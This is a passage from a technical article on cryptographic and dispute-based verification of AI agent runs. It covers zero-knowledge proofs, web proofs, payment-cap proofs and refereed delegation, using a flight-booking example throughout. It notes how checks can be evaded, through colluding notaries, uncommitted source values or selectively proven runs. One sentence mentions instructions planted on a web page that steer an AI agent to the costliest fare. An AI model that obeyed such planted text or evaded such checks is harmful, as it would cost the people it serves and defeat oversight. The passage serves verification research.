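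DeepProve also certifies the finished output instead of proving the generation step by step. Gailly and colleagues report about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer small model, with verification in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work across several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. DeepProve covers only the model, so the operator could still put any fare list in the prompt.

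### Web proofs

zkAgent ties each tool result to a proof of its own. For data from a website, this is a web proof, also called zkTLS. It stops the visitor from forging a record of the visit by withholding part of the shared TLS key until it is too late to forge anything. One common design uses a notary, a server that both the operator and the traveller trust:

1. The operator's software and the notary connect to the airline's site together. Each holds only a share of the key. The site needs no changes, because the connection looks like any other.
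2. The site sends the fare list, encrypted and with an authentication code. Without the notary's share, the operator cannot compute a valid code for a different list.
3. The operator commits to the encrypted reply, and only then does the notary release its share.
4. The notary signs the commitment together with the site's name and the time.
5. The operator decrypts the reply. It can now show the list to the traveller, or prove a statement about it without revealing the rest.

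The traveller learns that a server holding the airline's certificate sent this data, in answer to this request, at about this time. This depends on the notary not colluding with the operator, since the two could pool their shares and forge any page. Putting a web proof inside a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run doesn't remove that dependence.

The data can still be wrong or misleading. The web proof would be valid even if the site showed other visitors a lower fare, or if somebody planted instructions on the page for AI agents to pick the most expensive ticket.

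The operator also chooses what to request and reveal. A search for the wrong date returns authentic fares, so the proof has to include the request. An operator that reveals only the line with the $372 fare can hide the $289 one. Tying the proof to the transcript shows the traveller that the model read the list the site sent, but the operator can still run the agent several times and prove only the run it prefers.

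Web proofs can also cover the calls to the model. Grigor and colleagues built their framework for an agent that rents its model through an API, and they accept web proofs, trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs for different parts of the run. In the flight example, a web proof would show that the provider's server returned the request to pay $372, so the operator could not have changed the amount. The traveller would still have to trust the provider about which model ran, but nobody would have to prove the model's computation, and the method works with any model the provider offers.

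Primus Labs builds such tools, and its documentation, *Verifiable AI Agent Execution*, describes a more basic use, which is to show that an agent called a language model instead of returning a prepared answer.

### Proofs that a program ran

Many tools, such as a calculator, a file search or a test suite, are programs that the operator or provider runs. They involve no outside website, so a web proof doesn't apply. For these tools, zkAgent uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a simulated computer that has a fixed set of instructions and can produce a proof for any program written for it.

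In *Binding Agent ID*, the prover commits to the program's code and records the machine's initial state, s₀, and its state after each instruction, s₁ through s_T. The equations require the first state to contain the input and the last to contain the output. Each later state must follow from the previous one under the instruction at that point in the committed program.

Suppose the operator's software removes non-refundable fares before the model reads the list. A web proof shows which list the airline sent, and a zkVM proof shows that the filter turned it into the shorter list in the transcript. The verifier also has to check that the output of one proof is the input of the next, usually by comparing commitments. Otherwise the operator could combine a genuine fare list from Monday with Tuesday's booking.

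A zkVM proof shows that the committed program ran, but the traveller still has to know what that program does. If a filter has a bug that drops the cheapest fare, proofs of its runs are still valid.

### What zkAgent achieved

Wang and colleagues report that proving a 512-token GPT-2 transcript took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total. They say this is 767 times faster than zkGPT, which at that ratio would take about 44 hours. Verification took 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361.09 seconds for zkGPT.

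That last gap depends heavily on the baseline. The 4,361 seconds assumes one zkGPT proof per token, or about 8.5 seconds to verify each of 512 proofs. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 0.33 seconds to verify one zkGPT proof, on a shorter text and a different machine, and at that speed 512 proofs would take under three minutes. zkAgent would still be hundreds of times faster to verify, but not ten thousand times. Its proving speed is close to DeepProve's 174 tokens a minute, or about 0.34 seconds per token, but its proof also covers the tool results.

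Wang and colleagues also proved what they call a real-world coding-assistant execution in 99.74 seconds and verified the proof in 0.28 seconds. Their abstract does not name the model or the tools. At the GPT-2 rate, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens, fewer than a coding agent today can read from a single file. So either the transcript was short or the model was small, and quite possibly both.

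GPT-2 is also very different from the models that agents use now. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens and was never trained to call tools. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the FlashProve tests, uses more than a hundred times as many weights per token as GPT-2.

Provers for single replies can already handle models of that size quickly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve does that in about nine seconds. It still has an overhead of 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary software, plus 39 minutes of preparation for each model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

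Text length is a harder limit for agents. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens, barely enough for the small flight transcript above. Attestable, a start-up, claims 16,000 tokens for Gemma 4 31B, which can read up to 256,000. As of August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company had published nothing that would let anyone repeat the test. Solberg's Sable has reached 16,384 tokens, but the code-reading agents that most need verification process far more.

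An engineer could probably attach zkAgent's method for tool results to one of these faster provers, but the agent would have to run on the integer version of the model from the start. Ticong reports that all 192 test replies from an ordinary floating-point version contained at least one token that was not the integer version's top choice.

### Proving only that the payment obeyed a rule

The traveller may not care how the model reached its decision as long as it spent no more than $400. Proving that it stayed within this limit involves one number and takes milliseconds, whatever the model's size, because the proof doesn't cover the model.

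Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built and timed a system of this kind. In the case study, one agent wants to place a client's order for $7.35 million, and another must confirm that the order is below a $10 million cap without learning the amount.

The method starts from a Pedersen commitment, C = vG + rH, where v is the amount and r is a random number that hides it. G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added, but nobody knows a practical way to recover v from vG. Adding or subtracting two commitments gives a commitment to the sum or difference of their amounts.

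For the flight, the operator commits to v = 372. The verifier computes 400G − C on its own, which gives a commitment to 400 − 372 = 28 without revealing 372 or 28. The operator then proves that both hidden numbers lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. If the fare had been $450, the difference would be −50. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, so −50 would become a number with more than 70 digits, far outside that range, and the operator could not produce the proof.

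The amount itself also needs a range proof, to show that it isn't negative. An operator that could commit to −$400 would pass the test, and could use the negative amount to offset other payments in a total. Totals need checking too, since two payments of $372 each stay under $400 while their sum doesn't. The verifier can add the two commitments and test the sum against the cap, provided it has received a commitment for every payment.

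Gopalakrishna tested two ways to prove the range, both on one virtual processor core. The simpler one commits to each binary digit and proves that each is 0 or 1. For a 32-bit number, proving took 749 milliseconds and the proof was 28.3 kB. With Bulletproofs, a method that compresses the same statement, proving took 6.2 milliseconds, the proof was 608 bytes, and verification took 1.0 millisecond. These times are for a single range, and the cap needs two, so the actual times are closer to twice as long. By the paper's formula, one combined proof of both ranges would take 672 bytes.

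The proof is one part of a gateway that decides whether an action may go ahead:

1. A governance team writes the rule and signs it. Agents can't register rules of their own, because a compromised agent could simply set itself a higher cap.
2. For each request, the gateway issues a fresh random number and names the order in question. The gateway is a small program that contains no language model.
3. A prover next to the data fetches the amount, commits to it and builds the proof. The hash that replaces the verifier's questions covers the random number, the order and the version of the rule, so the proof is useless for any other order.
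4. The gateway checks the proof and adds an entry to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one.
5. The order goes through if the proof is valid. Without a valid proof, the gateway refuses it.

Gopalakrishna ran this over two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Neither has a field for a proof, so Gopalakrishna proposes one. The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for other orders, and rules without a proper signature. Two thousand random forgery attempts also failed, though Gopalakrishna rightly notes that this checks the software and doesn't replace the mathematical argument. The full sequence took about 1.5 seconds with the slower method. For Bulletproofs, Gopalakrishna estimates about 7 milliseconds plus input and output, based on the separate parts.

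The traveller's bank sees the amount of the flight booking anyway and can check it against the $400 limit itself. The zero-knowledge version is more useful when the checker shouldn't see the amount, for example when an employer wants to confirm that staff trips stay within policy without collecting every fare.

More complicated rules need a program to interpret them, and the proof is then only as reliable as that interpreter. *[Draft/Idea] Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain standard, acknowledges that an interpreter that ignored its rules and approved everything would still produce valid proofs. The draft recommends publishing a machine-checked proof that the interpreter matches a readable reference version.

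### The source-integrity gap

Suppose the operator charges $450 to the card but commits to 372. The commitment is well formed, the difference from the $400 limit is 28, and both range proofs pass. The traveller now holds a valid proof that some number is below 400, but that number is not the amount charged.

The proof shows that the rule was applied to the committed value, but nothing guarantees that this value matches the true one in the source system. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap, and the paper treats it, rather than the computation needed for proving, as the main limit on enforcing rules with cryptography.

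The simplest remedy is for the source of the amount, the card processor, to build the commitment itself or sign the amount so that the operator has to use it. Both options need the processor's cooperation. A web proof from the processor's site would not need it, and would show that the processor reported a charge of $372.

Gopalakrishna's own remedy is to read the amount and commit to it inside a trusted execution environment. To stop an attacker from pairing the hardware's signed statement with somebody else's proof, the statement contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the order and the gateway's random number. The range proof uses a hash of the signed statement as one of its inputs, so changing either the statement or the proof invalidates the pair.

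So far the evidence is only about the design. Gopalakrishna tested it with software that imitates the hardware's signature, using a key that anyone can derive, and says this establishes no security property. A protected program may also receive false input from the machine around it. On Amazon's version, for instance, the program can reach the outside world only through the host computer. To keep the host from changing the data, the program's end of the encrypted connection to the data source has to be inside the protected memory. Gopalakrishna specifies this but has not built it.

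Even if the amount is true, the proof covers only the payment that went through the gateway. Proofs would cover everything the operator might do with the card only if the party that releases the money refused every payment without one.

### Proving which software and tools the agent had

Another approach is to prove that the agent's whole program is the expected one. *Binding Agent ID* (BAID) uses a commitment to the agent's program as the agent's identity and registers it on a blockchain. When the agent deals with somebody, a zkVM proof shows that it is running the registered program. BAID also ties the agent to an owner, whom it recognises by biometric data such as a face or fingerprint. The owner grants the agent permissions in signed credentials.

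For the flight, the traveller or an auditor could read the operator's program and find a line that refuses any payment above $400. The proof would then show that this program handled the booking. This covers more than the rule proof because it includes the code around the payment. When the operator rents the model, though, the model's replies come from outside the program and need their own web proof or inference proof.

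Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that BAID doesn't detect when an agent gains new tools. Agents can now find tools while they run, often through the Model Context Protocol. A flight agent that picks up a tool for buying gift cards still runs the same program, so its commitment doesn't change and the proof remains valid.

Zhou's alternative is a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's complete list of tools, with the version, code hash and permissions of each. Before the agent gets access to something sensitive, such as the card, the verifier hashes the agent's current list and compares the two hashes. Adding the gift-card tool would change the hash, and the agent would lose access until a person or organisation approved a new certificate. The traveller's preferences and the conversation can change without affecting the hash, because they are not part of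 the list. For tools with secret code, Zhou hashes only the public description, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

To check what the agent did, Zhou has a verifier run the model again on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs. A short zero-knowledge proof can then show that the outputs match without revealing them. The version with this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify, far less than any of the proofs of a whole model. The proof covers only the comparison of the two texts. The evidence about the model comes from the second run, which someone has to do honestly, on a model that gives nearly the same answer twice. Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in how reliably nine models from seven providers repeat their answers.

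Repeated checks give a statistical guarantee. If an agent departs from its declared model in a fraction ε of its runs, it passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Zhou derives from this that after n passes, ε is at most 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. With α at 5%, ten passes still allow a departure rate of up to 26%, and a hundred passes lower that limit to 3%. An operator that cheats on one booking in fifty has about a 13% chance of passing a hundred checks.

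Zhou also proves that such evidence is only as strong as the weakest agent in a chain. If the flight agent passes the search to another company's agent that nobody can verify, checking the flight agent shows only that it handled the fares correctly after receiving them.

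## How does a dispute single out one wrong step?

Zhou's verifier runs the model a second time and compares the outputs. When they differ, someone has to find out which is right. Suppose the operator reports that the model asked to pay $372, but a challenger who ran the same model on the same conversation gets a request to pay $289. The traveller can't settle this on a laptop, because the model is too big to run there. A blockchain is even less suited to running it. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) note in *opML* that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of whole numbers on Ethereum, a large smart-contract blockchain, would use over 3 billion gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. That is far more than fits in one block.

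The traveller could ask several parties to run the model and take the majority answer. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that this works only if most of the parties are honest, whereas a dispute procedure needs only one honest party.

### Refereed delegation

The method comes from *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011). A client with little computing power gives the same task to several servers and is guaranteed to find the correct answer as long as one server is honest. The protocol works for any efficient computation and needs no cryptography beyond a hash function. Its prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers. The longer journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol for a narrower class of computations.

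A computation is a sequence of states, where a state is everything in the computer's memory at one moment, and a fixed rule turns each state into the next. If two parties start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first step after which their states differ. Both parties entered that step in the same state, and the rule allows only one next state, so at least one of them got it wrong. A referee can ignore the rest of the computation and carry out that step alone.

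The parties must agree on the starting state, which for a language model means the same weights, conversation and random seed. The rule for computing each step must also give the same result on every computer that follows it correctly, which floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

### A dispute over a million steps

Suppose the computation takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps and the operator's version goes wrong at step 700,000. The challenger ran every step correctly but doesn't know where the operator went wrong. They can find the step by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, which takes far fewer hashes than each sending the referee a hash of every state, over a million apiece.

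| Round | Last state both accept | State in dispute | Midpoint | Same hash at the midpoint? | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 524,288 | 786,432 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 655,360 | 786,432 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,998 | 700,000 | 699,999 | Yes | 1 |

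In opML, the referee is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. When the second round begins, the contract has recorded one hash for state 524,288, which both parties accept, and two different hashes for state 1,048,576.

1. The challenger commits to its own state 786,432, the midpoint, by posting the state's hash.
2. The operator compares the hash with that of its own state 786,432 and posts "agree" or "disagree". Its states have been wrong since step 700,000, so the hashes differ and it disagrees.
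3. The contract records the challenger's hash for state 786,432 as the new end of the dispute. If the operator had agreed, state 786,432 would have become the new start.
4. Each post has a deadline, and a party that misses one loses the dispute.

Conway and colleagues call for a timeout penalty but don't set its terms. The simplest rule that works is that whoever times out forfeits the dispute. Without a penalty, an operator about to lose could stop answering and the dispute would never end.

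After 20 rounds, only the step from state 699,999 to state 700,000 remains. In opML, each step is one instruction of a simulated processor, and the hash of a state is the root of a Merkle tree over the processor's memory. The tree has 2²⁷ leaves of 32 bytes each, 4 GB in total. The challenger gives the contract the few leaves that the instruction uses, each with the 27 hashes that link it to the root. The contract checks these against the root that both parties accepted, executes the instruction and computes the new root. If the new root matches the one the challenger claimed, the challenger has a valid fraud proof and wins. Otherwise the operator wins.

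The operator gains nothing by lying during the search. If it rejects a correct midpoint, the dispute moves to the first half, where the challenger's hashes are also correct. If it accepts the midpoint, the second half starts from a correct state. Either way, the dispute ends at a step that the challenger computed correctly and the operator denies. An honest operator is also protected against a false challenge. It accepts only correct midpoints, so the last step starts from a correct state and ends in one that the challenger got wrong, and the contract detects the error by executing the step itself.

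Splitting the disputed stretch eight ways takes fewer rounds than halving it. In each round, the challenger posts seven evenly spaced hashes, and the operator names the first one it disputes. Six rounds reduce 1,048,576 steps to four, and a seventh isolates the wrong one. The challenger posts up to 49 hashes instead of 20 but waits for the operator seven times instead of 20.

Conway and colleagues also suggest stopping the search early. If a zkVM can prove 1,024 instructions at a time, the parties need only narrow the dispute to a stretch that long, which takes ten halvings or four eight-way rounds. The contract then checks a short proof instead of executing an instruction. The zero-knowledge proof is practical because it covers only a thousandth of the computation and is needed only when somebody raises a dispute.

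### Two searches for one model

According to Allen and colleagues, Arbitrum and Optimism already use optimistic protocols of this kind. Both are rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results there. They run many simple computations on a simulated processor much like the one above.

This design is hard to apply to language models because they write an enormous number of intermediate results to memory. For each write, the simulated processor has to update the Merkle tree, which takes 27 hashes in a tree with 27 levels. As of August 2026, Allen and colleagues judged that the rollup design had not been applicable to machine learning, and they gave this overhead as the likely reason.

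opML ran into two further limits. The simulated processor executes one instruction after another, so neither party could use a GPU to retrace the computation during a dispute. It is also a MIPS machine, a simple processor design that can address at most 4 GB of memory. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes up about 26 GB, so it doesn't fit.

Conway and colleagues search for the disputed step in two stages. They first treat the model as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplications, that feed their results into later nodes. Both parties compute the nodes at full speed on their own hardware, and a halving search finds a node whose inputs both accept but whose result they dispute. The method then translates that node into processor instructions and searches again for the single disputed instruction, which the contract executes.

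The data for one node could still be too large for the simulated processor to hold at once, so the processor starts with only a hash of the data, fetches each piece when an instruction needs it, and discards it afterwards. Conway and colleagues call this lazy loading.

The two searches must also use the same data, or a cheat could win the second with different inputs. Setting up the processor's starting memory from the accepted inputs is too much work for an Ethereum contract, so opML uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the setup is correct. At the end, a Merkle proof links the processor's output to the node's disputed result.

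Searching first for the disputed node and then for the disputed instruction within it reduces the work between rounds, but not the number of rounds. Suppose a model has 1,024 nodes and each takes 2²⁰ instructions, about a billion in total. One search over all the instructions takes 30 rounds, and the two searches take 10 and 20. With two searches, though, the parties simulate one node instead of 1,024 and hash about a million states instead of a billion.

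Conway and colleagues say that opML can run LLaMA on an ordinary PC without a GPU. They calculate that the gain from the second search equals the speed-up a GPU gives over the simulated processor, often tens or hundreds of times. Anchuri and colleagues point out that the opML paper provides no experiments on disputes over large models.

A single node can also be very large, such as a matrix multiplication inside a big model. Retracing it instruction by instruction loses all the parallelism that makes it fast on a GPU. Allen and colleagues think this limits how far opML can scale. Conway and colleagues expect to add a third search within such nodes.

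Other designs don't simulate a processor. Agatha, a Microsoft Research system that predates opML, runs its dispute over the model's graph of operations, but it needs a graph of fixed size and cannot handle programs whose next step depends on the data. According to Allen and colleagues, the newer Arbigraph removes that restriction. Its parties commit to one graph that describes the program, including its branches, and to another that records its execution. Memory access then takes constant time, and the parties can work in parallel.

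### A referee that can multiply matrices

The long search over instructions is necessary because the contract can do very little computation. A laptop can't run a large model, but it can multiply two matrices. Verde, which Arun and colleagues developed at Gensyn, uses a referee about as powerful as a laptop, and the client can be that referee. Several providers run the same job. If their results differ, the referee looks for the step where they diverged, and then for the operator (a single operation in the model's graph) where they diverged.

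The researchers explain the method for training, where a step is one update of the model's weights, and say that it extends directly to inference. In inference, a step would be one pass through the model, which produces one token of the reply.

Hashing the full state after every training step would be slow. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it took around 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. The providers therefore save checkpoints only at intervals. Take a training run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints:

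1. While training, each provider saves a checkpoint every 400 steps. When their final results differ, both send the referee the hashes of all 20.
2. The referee finds the first hash that differs. Both providers run those 400 steps again from the last checkpoint they share, and this time save one every 20 steps.
3. The referee finds the first difference again. The providers repeat those 20 steps and save a checkpoint after each one, which isolates a single step.

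The referee compares whole lists instead of asking for midpoints, because sending fewer than 100 hashes at once is quicker. In this example, this takes three exchanges instead of 13 halvings.

Each provider repeats 400 steps, then 20, then the disputed step. That is 421 of 8,000 steps, or 5.3% of the original work. With N checkpoints at each level, the share is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, which stays under 6% for N = 20. With 100 checkpoints the share falls below 1.1%, but storage for the Llama model's weights grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

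The referee now has one training step in dispute. The providers run it once more and write a record for each operator. It lists the kind of operation, the operators it takes data from and passes data to, and hashes of the arrays of numbers that went in and came out. Each checkpoint hash is the Merkle root of these records, so a provider can't present one set of records now after committing to another earlier. The referee finds the first record that differs and asks both providers to reveal it. What it does next depends on the difference:

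- **The operation or its connections.** The referee knows the model that the client specified and can see which record fits it.
- **The hash of an input.** The input came either from the last shared checkpoint or from an earlier operator whose record both providers accept. A Merkle proof or the earlier record shows which hash is right.
- **The hash of an output.** The referee obtains the inputs and computes the operator itself.

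The referee has to do substantial computation only when an output is disputed. The largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication inside the attention step, and the referee can split it into smaller multiplications that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that resolving a dispute over one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

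The providers do most of the work. At least two of them run the whole job, so the client pays for at least twice the computation even if nobody cheats. The providers must also get identical numbers on different hardware, and RepOps, the library Arun and colleagues wrote for this, slows the model down further. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of running the job once. In early 2025, they compared this with at least 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs. Solberg's Sable has since narrowed that gap a lot but hasn't closed it.

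Verde's referee is too demanding for a smart contract. Ethereum's contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues left a contract version for future work. Allen and colleagues note that the referee also has to hold the entire program. A client who acts as referee doesn't need a blockchain, but an optimistic system on Ethereum would need a smaller final step.

Anchuri and colleagues, who proposed checking random paths through a network, also describe a dispute that ends at a single neuron. The referee then computes only one weighted sum, using weights that the providers reveal and link to the published commitment, so it never has to hold the model.

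The halving search needs one addition here. A neuron draws on many earlier neurons, and the parties may agree on the one just before it in the sequence but disagree on others. Each entry in a party's record therefore contains the neuron's activation and a hash of all the activations before it. Once two records differ, every later entry differs too, so the search finds the first neuron in dispute. Because the parties agree on all of that neuron's inputs, only one of their two claimed values can be the correct sum.

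### One honest party is enough

All these designs assume that at least one party is honest. Anchuri and colleagues prove that, in their version, the referee always accepts the correct claim if at least one of the two parties is honest. Arun and colleagues state the same guarantee for any number of providers, because the referee can settle disagreements between two providers at a time. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* extends the approach from two servers to many, uses a contract as the referee, and gives a security proof for both cases.

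The number of dishonest parties doesn't matter, because the referee checks one step instead of counting votes. If an operator posts a false result and nine of ten challengers have agreed to keep quiet, the tenth can still dispute the result and win.

The guarantee fails if all the parties lie. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute starts and the answer stands. If three providers give three different wrong answers, the referee catches two of them and accepts the third without detecting its error, because it only checks disputed steps.

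To win a dispute, an honest party has to run the computation, notice that its result differs from the one submitted, and answer every move before the deadline. Conway and colleagues also assume that nobody can block the party's messages to the contract and that it can get the data it needs.

For the flight booking, that data would include the model's weights and the whole conversation, so a provider with secret weights could accept only challengers it trusted with them. Conway and colleagues suggest a way to protect the privacy of the input, though they concede that the protection is incomplete. The provider would prove the model's first layers in zero knowledge and leave the remaining layers open to dispute, so challengers would see only intermediate numbers.

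Conway and colleagues also calculate the probability that at least one challenger is honest. If each of m challengers is dishonest with probability p, all of them are dishonest with probability pᵐ. With ten challengers and p = 0.5, this is about 0.1%, so at least one is honest about 99.9% of the time. A system that relied on an honest majority would need at least six of the ten to be honest, which would happen only about 38% of the time.

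The formula assumes that each challenger's honesty is independent of the others'. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude or share a fault, for example by using the same data centre. If all ten depend on one data centre, and there is a 50% chance that its owner is dishonest, the chance that nobody honest is checking is also 50%, not the 0.1% given by the formula.

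## What happens when two honest computers get different answers?

Verde's referee settles a dispute by computing one operation and ruling against the party whose result differs from its own. This is fair only if everyone who computes the operation correctly gets the same result, but honest parties using GPUs often get different results.

### The order of addition

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so they round after nearly every addition. Most programming languages use double precision by default, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In double precision:

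- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6

Both results follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, so neither computer has made a mistake. But the results have unrelated hashes, so a referee that compares only hashes can't tell a rounding difference from fraud.

Two honest computers can get different answers because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a computer that keeps only three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The effect grows with the number of terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals. Each entry in a language model's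 matrix products is a sum of thousands of terms, and a GPU may split that sum among many small processors.

### Why the order changes

When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU, it got the same bits every time. Differences between a language model's answers are often blamed on the GPU's processors finishing at unpredictable times, so that the GPU adds their results in a random order. The lab found that this explanation is mostly wrong.

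The main cause is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, split the sums differently depending on the number of requests. The traveller's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. The lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that split the sums the same way for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

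Different GPUs can also cause different answers. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that software libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs. Nvidia's tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication, also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. The researchers ran three models with three to eight billion parameters on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using a common 16-bit number format. Depending on the model and the test, at least two of the GPUs gave different answer texts for 31% to 100% of the questions.

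Some of the variation in the initial results came from the prompts rather than from arithmetic. The template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days started from different text, and up to 37.6% of the answers differed for that reason alone. A challenger who re-runs the flight booking a day later would have the same problem unless the record contains the exact text the model received.

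Greater precision makes different answers rarer, but nothing short of exact agreement eliminates them. LayerCast, a method from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), does the arithmetic in 32 bits, and Cooper and colleagues found that it cut the share of differing answers to at most 0.51%. Rounding changes a token when it shifts the gap between the top two candidates' scores by more than the gap itself. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, where the top token was at most about 10% more likely than the next. Below that, the share of positions shrinks in proportion to the gap, so ten times the precision leaves a tenth as many changed tokens.

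A dispute is much stricter than a comparison of answers, because the parties exchange hashes of intermediate results. With LayerCast, an A100 and an L40S nearly always chose the same token, but the gap between the top two scores matched to the last bit at only 4% of positions. An honest operator with one GPU and an honest challenger with the other would disagree almost from the first operation. The referee would then rule against the one whose hardware differed from the referee's, and that honest party would lose its bond.

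### Fixing the order on all hardware

Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, Verde's library, to make every GPU add in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product AB is the sum of A[i][k] × B[k][j] over all values of k. The entries don't depend on each other, so the GPU can compute them in any order and many at a time. Within each entry, RepOps always starts at k = 0 and adds the terms one after another. It also replaces the library versions of functions such as the exponential, because those versions can differ between machines.

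The GPU is slower because it can no longer split the long sums. The paper's overhead figures vary. For large matrices, it reports under 30% in one place and 30–60% in another, while its benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. For small matrices, the overhead is around 200%. A Llama model with one billion parameters took 58% longer to run on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, which has less memory. With eight billion parameters, it took 98% longer on a larger A100.

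These figures compare RepOps with ordinary software that also uses 32-bit numbers. Providers commonly serve models in 16 bits, which is faster, so their overhead would be higher. RepOps also runs on only one GPU at a time, while the largest models need many. Arun and colleagues leave multi-GPU support to future work.

ReproFuse, built by Cooper and colleagues, keeps more of the GPU busy. It divides each long sum into segments that depend only on the size of the matrices, computes the segments in parallel, and adds them up in a fixed order. It uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the IEEE standard exactly, instead of the tensor cores. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, and its matrix products were identical to the last bit on all three GPUs. However, the H100 loses its main advantage without the tensor cores, and most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the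 H100.

ReproFuse doesn't yet cover the attention step, which still uses kernels that differ between GPUs. Across the twelve combinations of model and test, only one question produced different text on different GPUs, and its final answer was still the same. But the gap between the top two scores on the H100 exactly matched the gap on the other GPUs at only 9.6% of positions, so a referee who requires identical bits would still find disagreements between honest parties.

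### Fixing the machine

A system can require everyone to use the same type of GPU instead of making different types agree. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that takes this approach. Each request specifies the type of GPU, the driver version, a hash of the software package, the rule for choosing tokens and the random seed. The operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output. Anyone who repeats the run on the same setup should get the same output, byte for byte, so they can check it by comparing two hashes.

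When somebody files a full challenge in EigenAI, a committee re-runs the whole request instead of searching for the wrong step. The members run it inside trusted execution environments, which keep the customer's data private. The system draws them at random, weighted by the money they have staked, and each votes on whether its output equals the operator's. If at least two thirds vote yes, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses its bond and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

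A single honest re-run is enough to detect fraud, as Alves and colleagues point out, but the verdict depends on the committee. In a committee of nine, an honest operator needs six matching votes, so four dishonest members could have it punished. The rule as written would then replace the operator's output with that of the five honest members, which is the same. Verde's referee computes the answer itself, so the number of liars doesn't matter there.

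The tests support the claim that results repeat exactly within one type of GPU. Alves and colleagues ran a set of 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines and hashed each prompt with the scores and tokens it produced. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. Outputs also matched when the researchers changed the batch size by up to 20% or ran other work on the GPU at the same time. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, although the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. Faulty memory caused some mismatches during testing, so operators must now switch on error correction.

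EigenAI's complete inference had only about 1.8% more latency, and its matrix kernels were 2% to 5% slower than Nvidia's own library. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies with its deterministic kernels, which it had barely optimised. The baselines differ, because EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, an engine with a small amount of numerical code, while the lab modified vLLM, a server designed for many simultaneous requests. EigenAI's 1.8% may therefore not hold for a provider with a heavily optimised service.

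The main drawback is a restricted choice of hardware. An operator with A100s can't serve a request that names the H100, and a challenger needs the same GPU as the operator. If the traveller's bank wanted to check the booking two years later, it would have to find an H100 and install the old driver. Some of the Nvidia code is also closed, so outsiders can test whether it repeats its results but can't read it to see how.

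### Accepting answers within a band

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) lets the operator and the challenger use different GPUs and accepts small differences between their results. Choosing the tolerance is difficult because any tolerance that allows for rounding also leaves some room for cheating. TAO sets two kinds of tolerance for each operation in the model.

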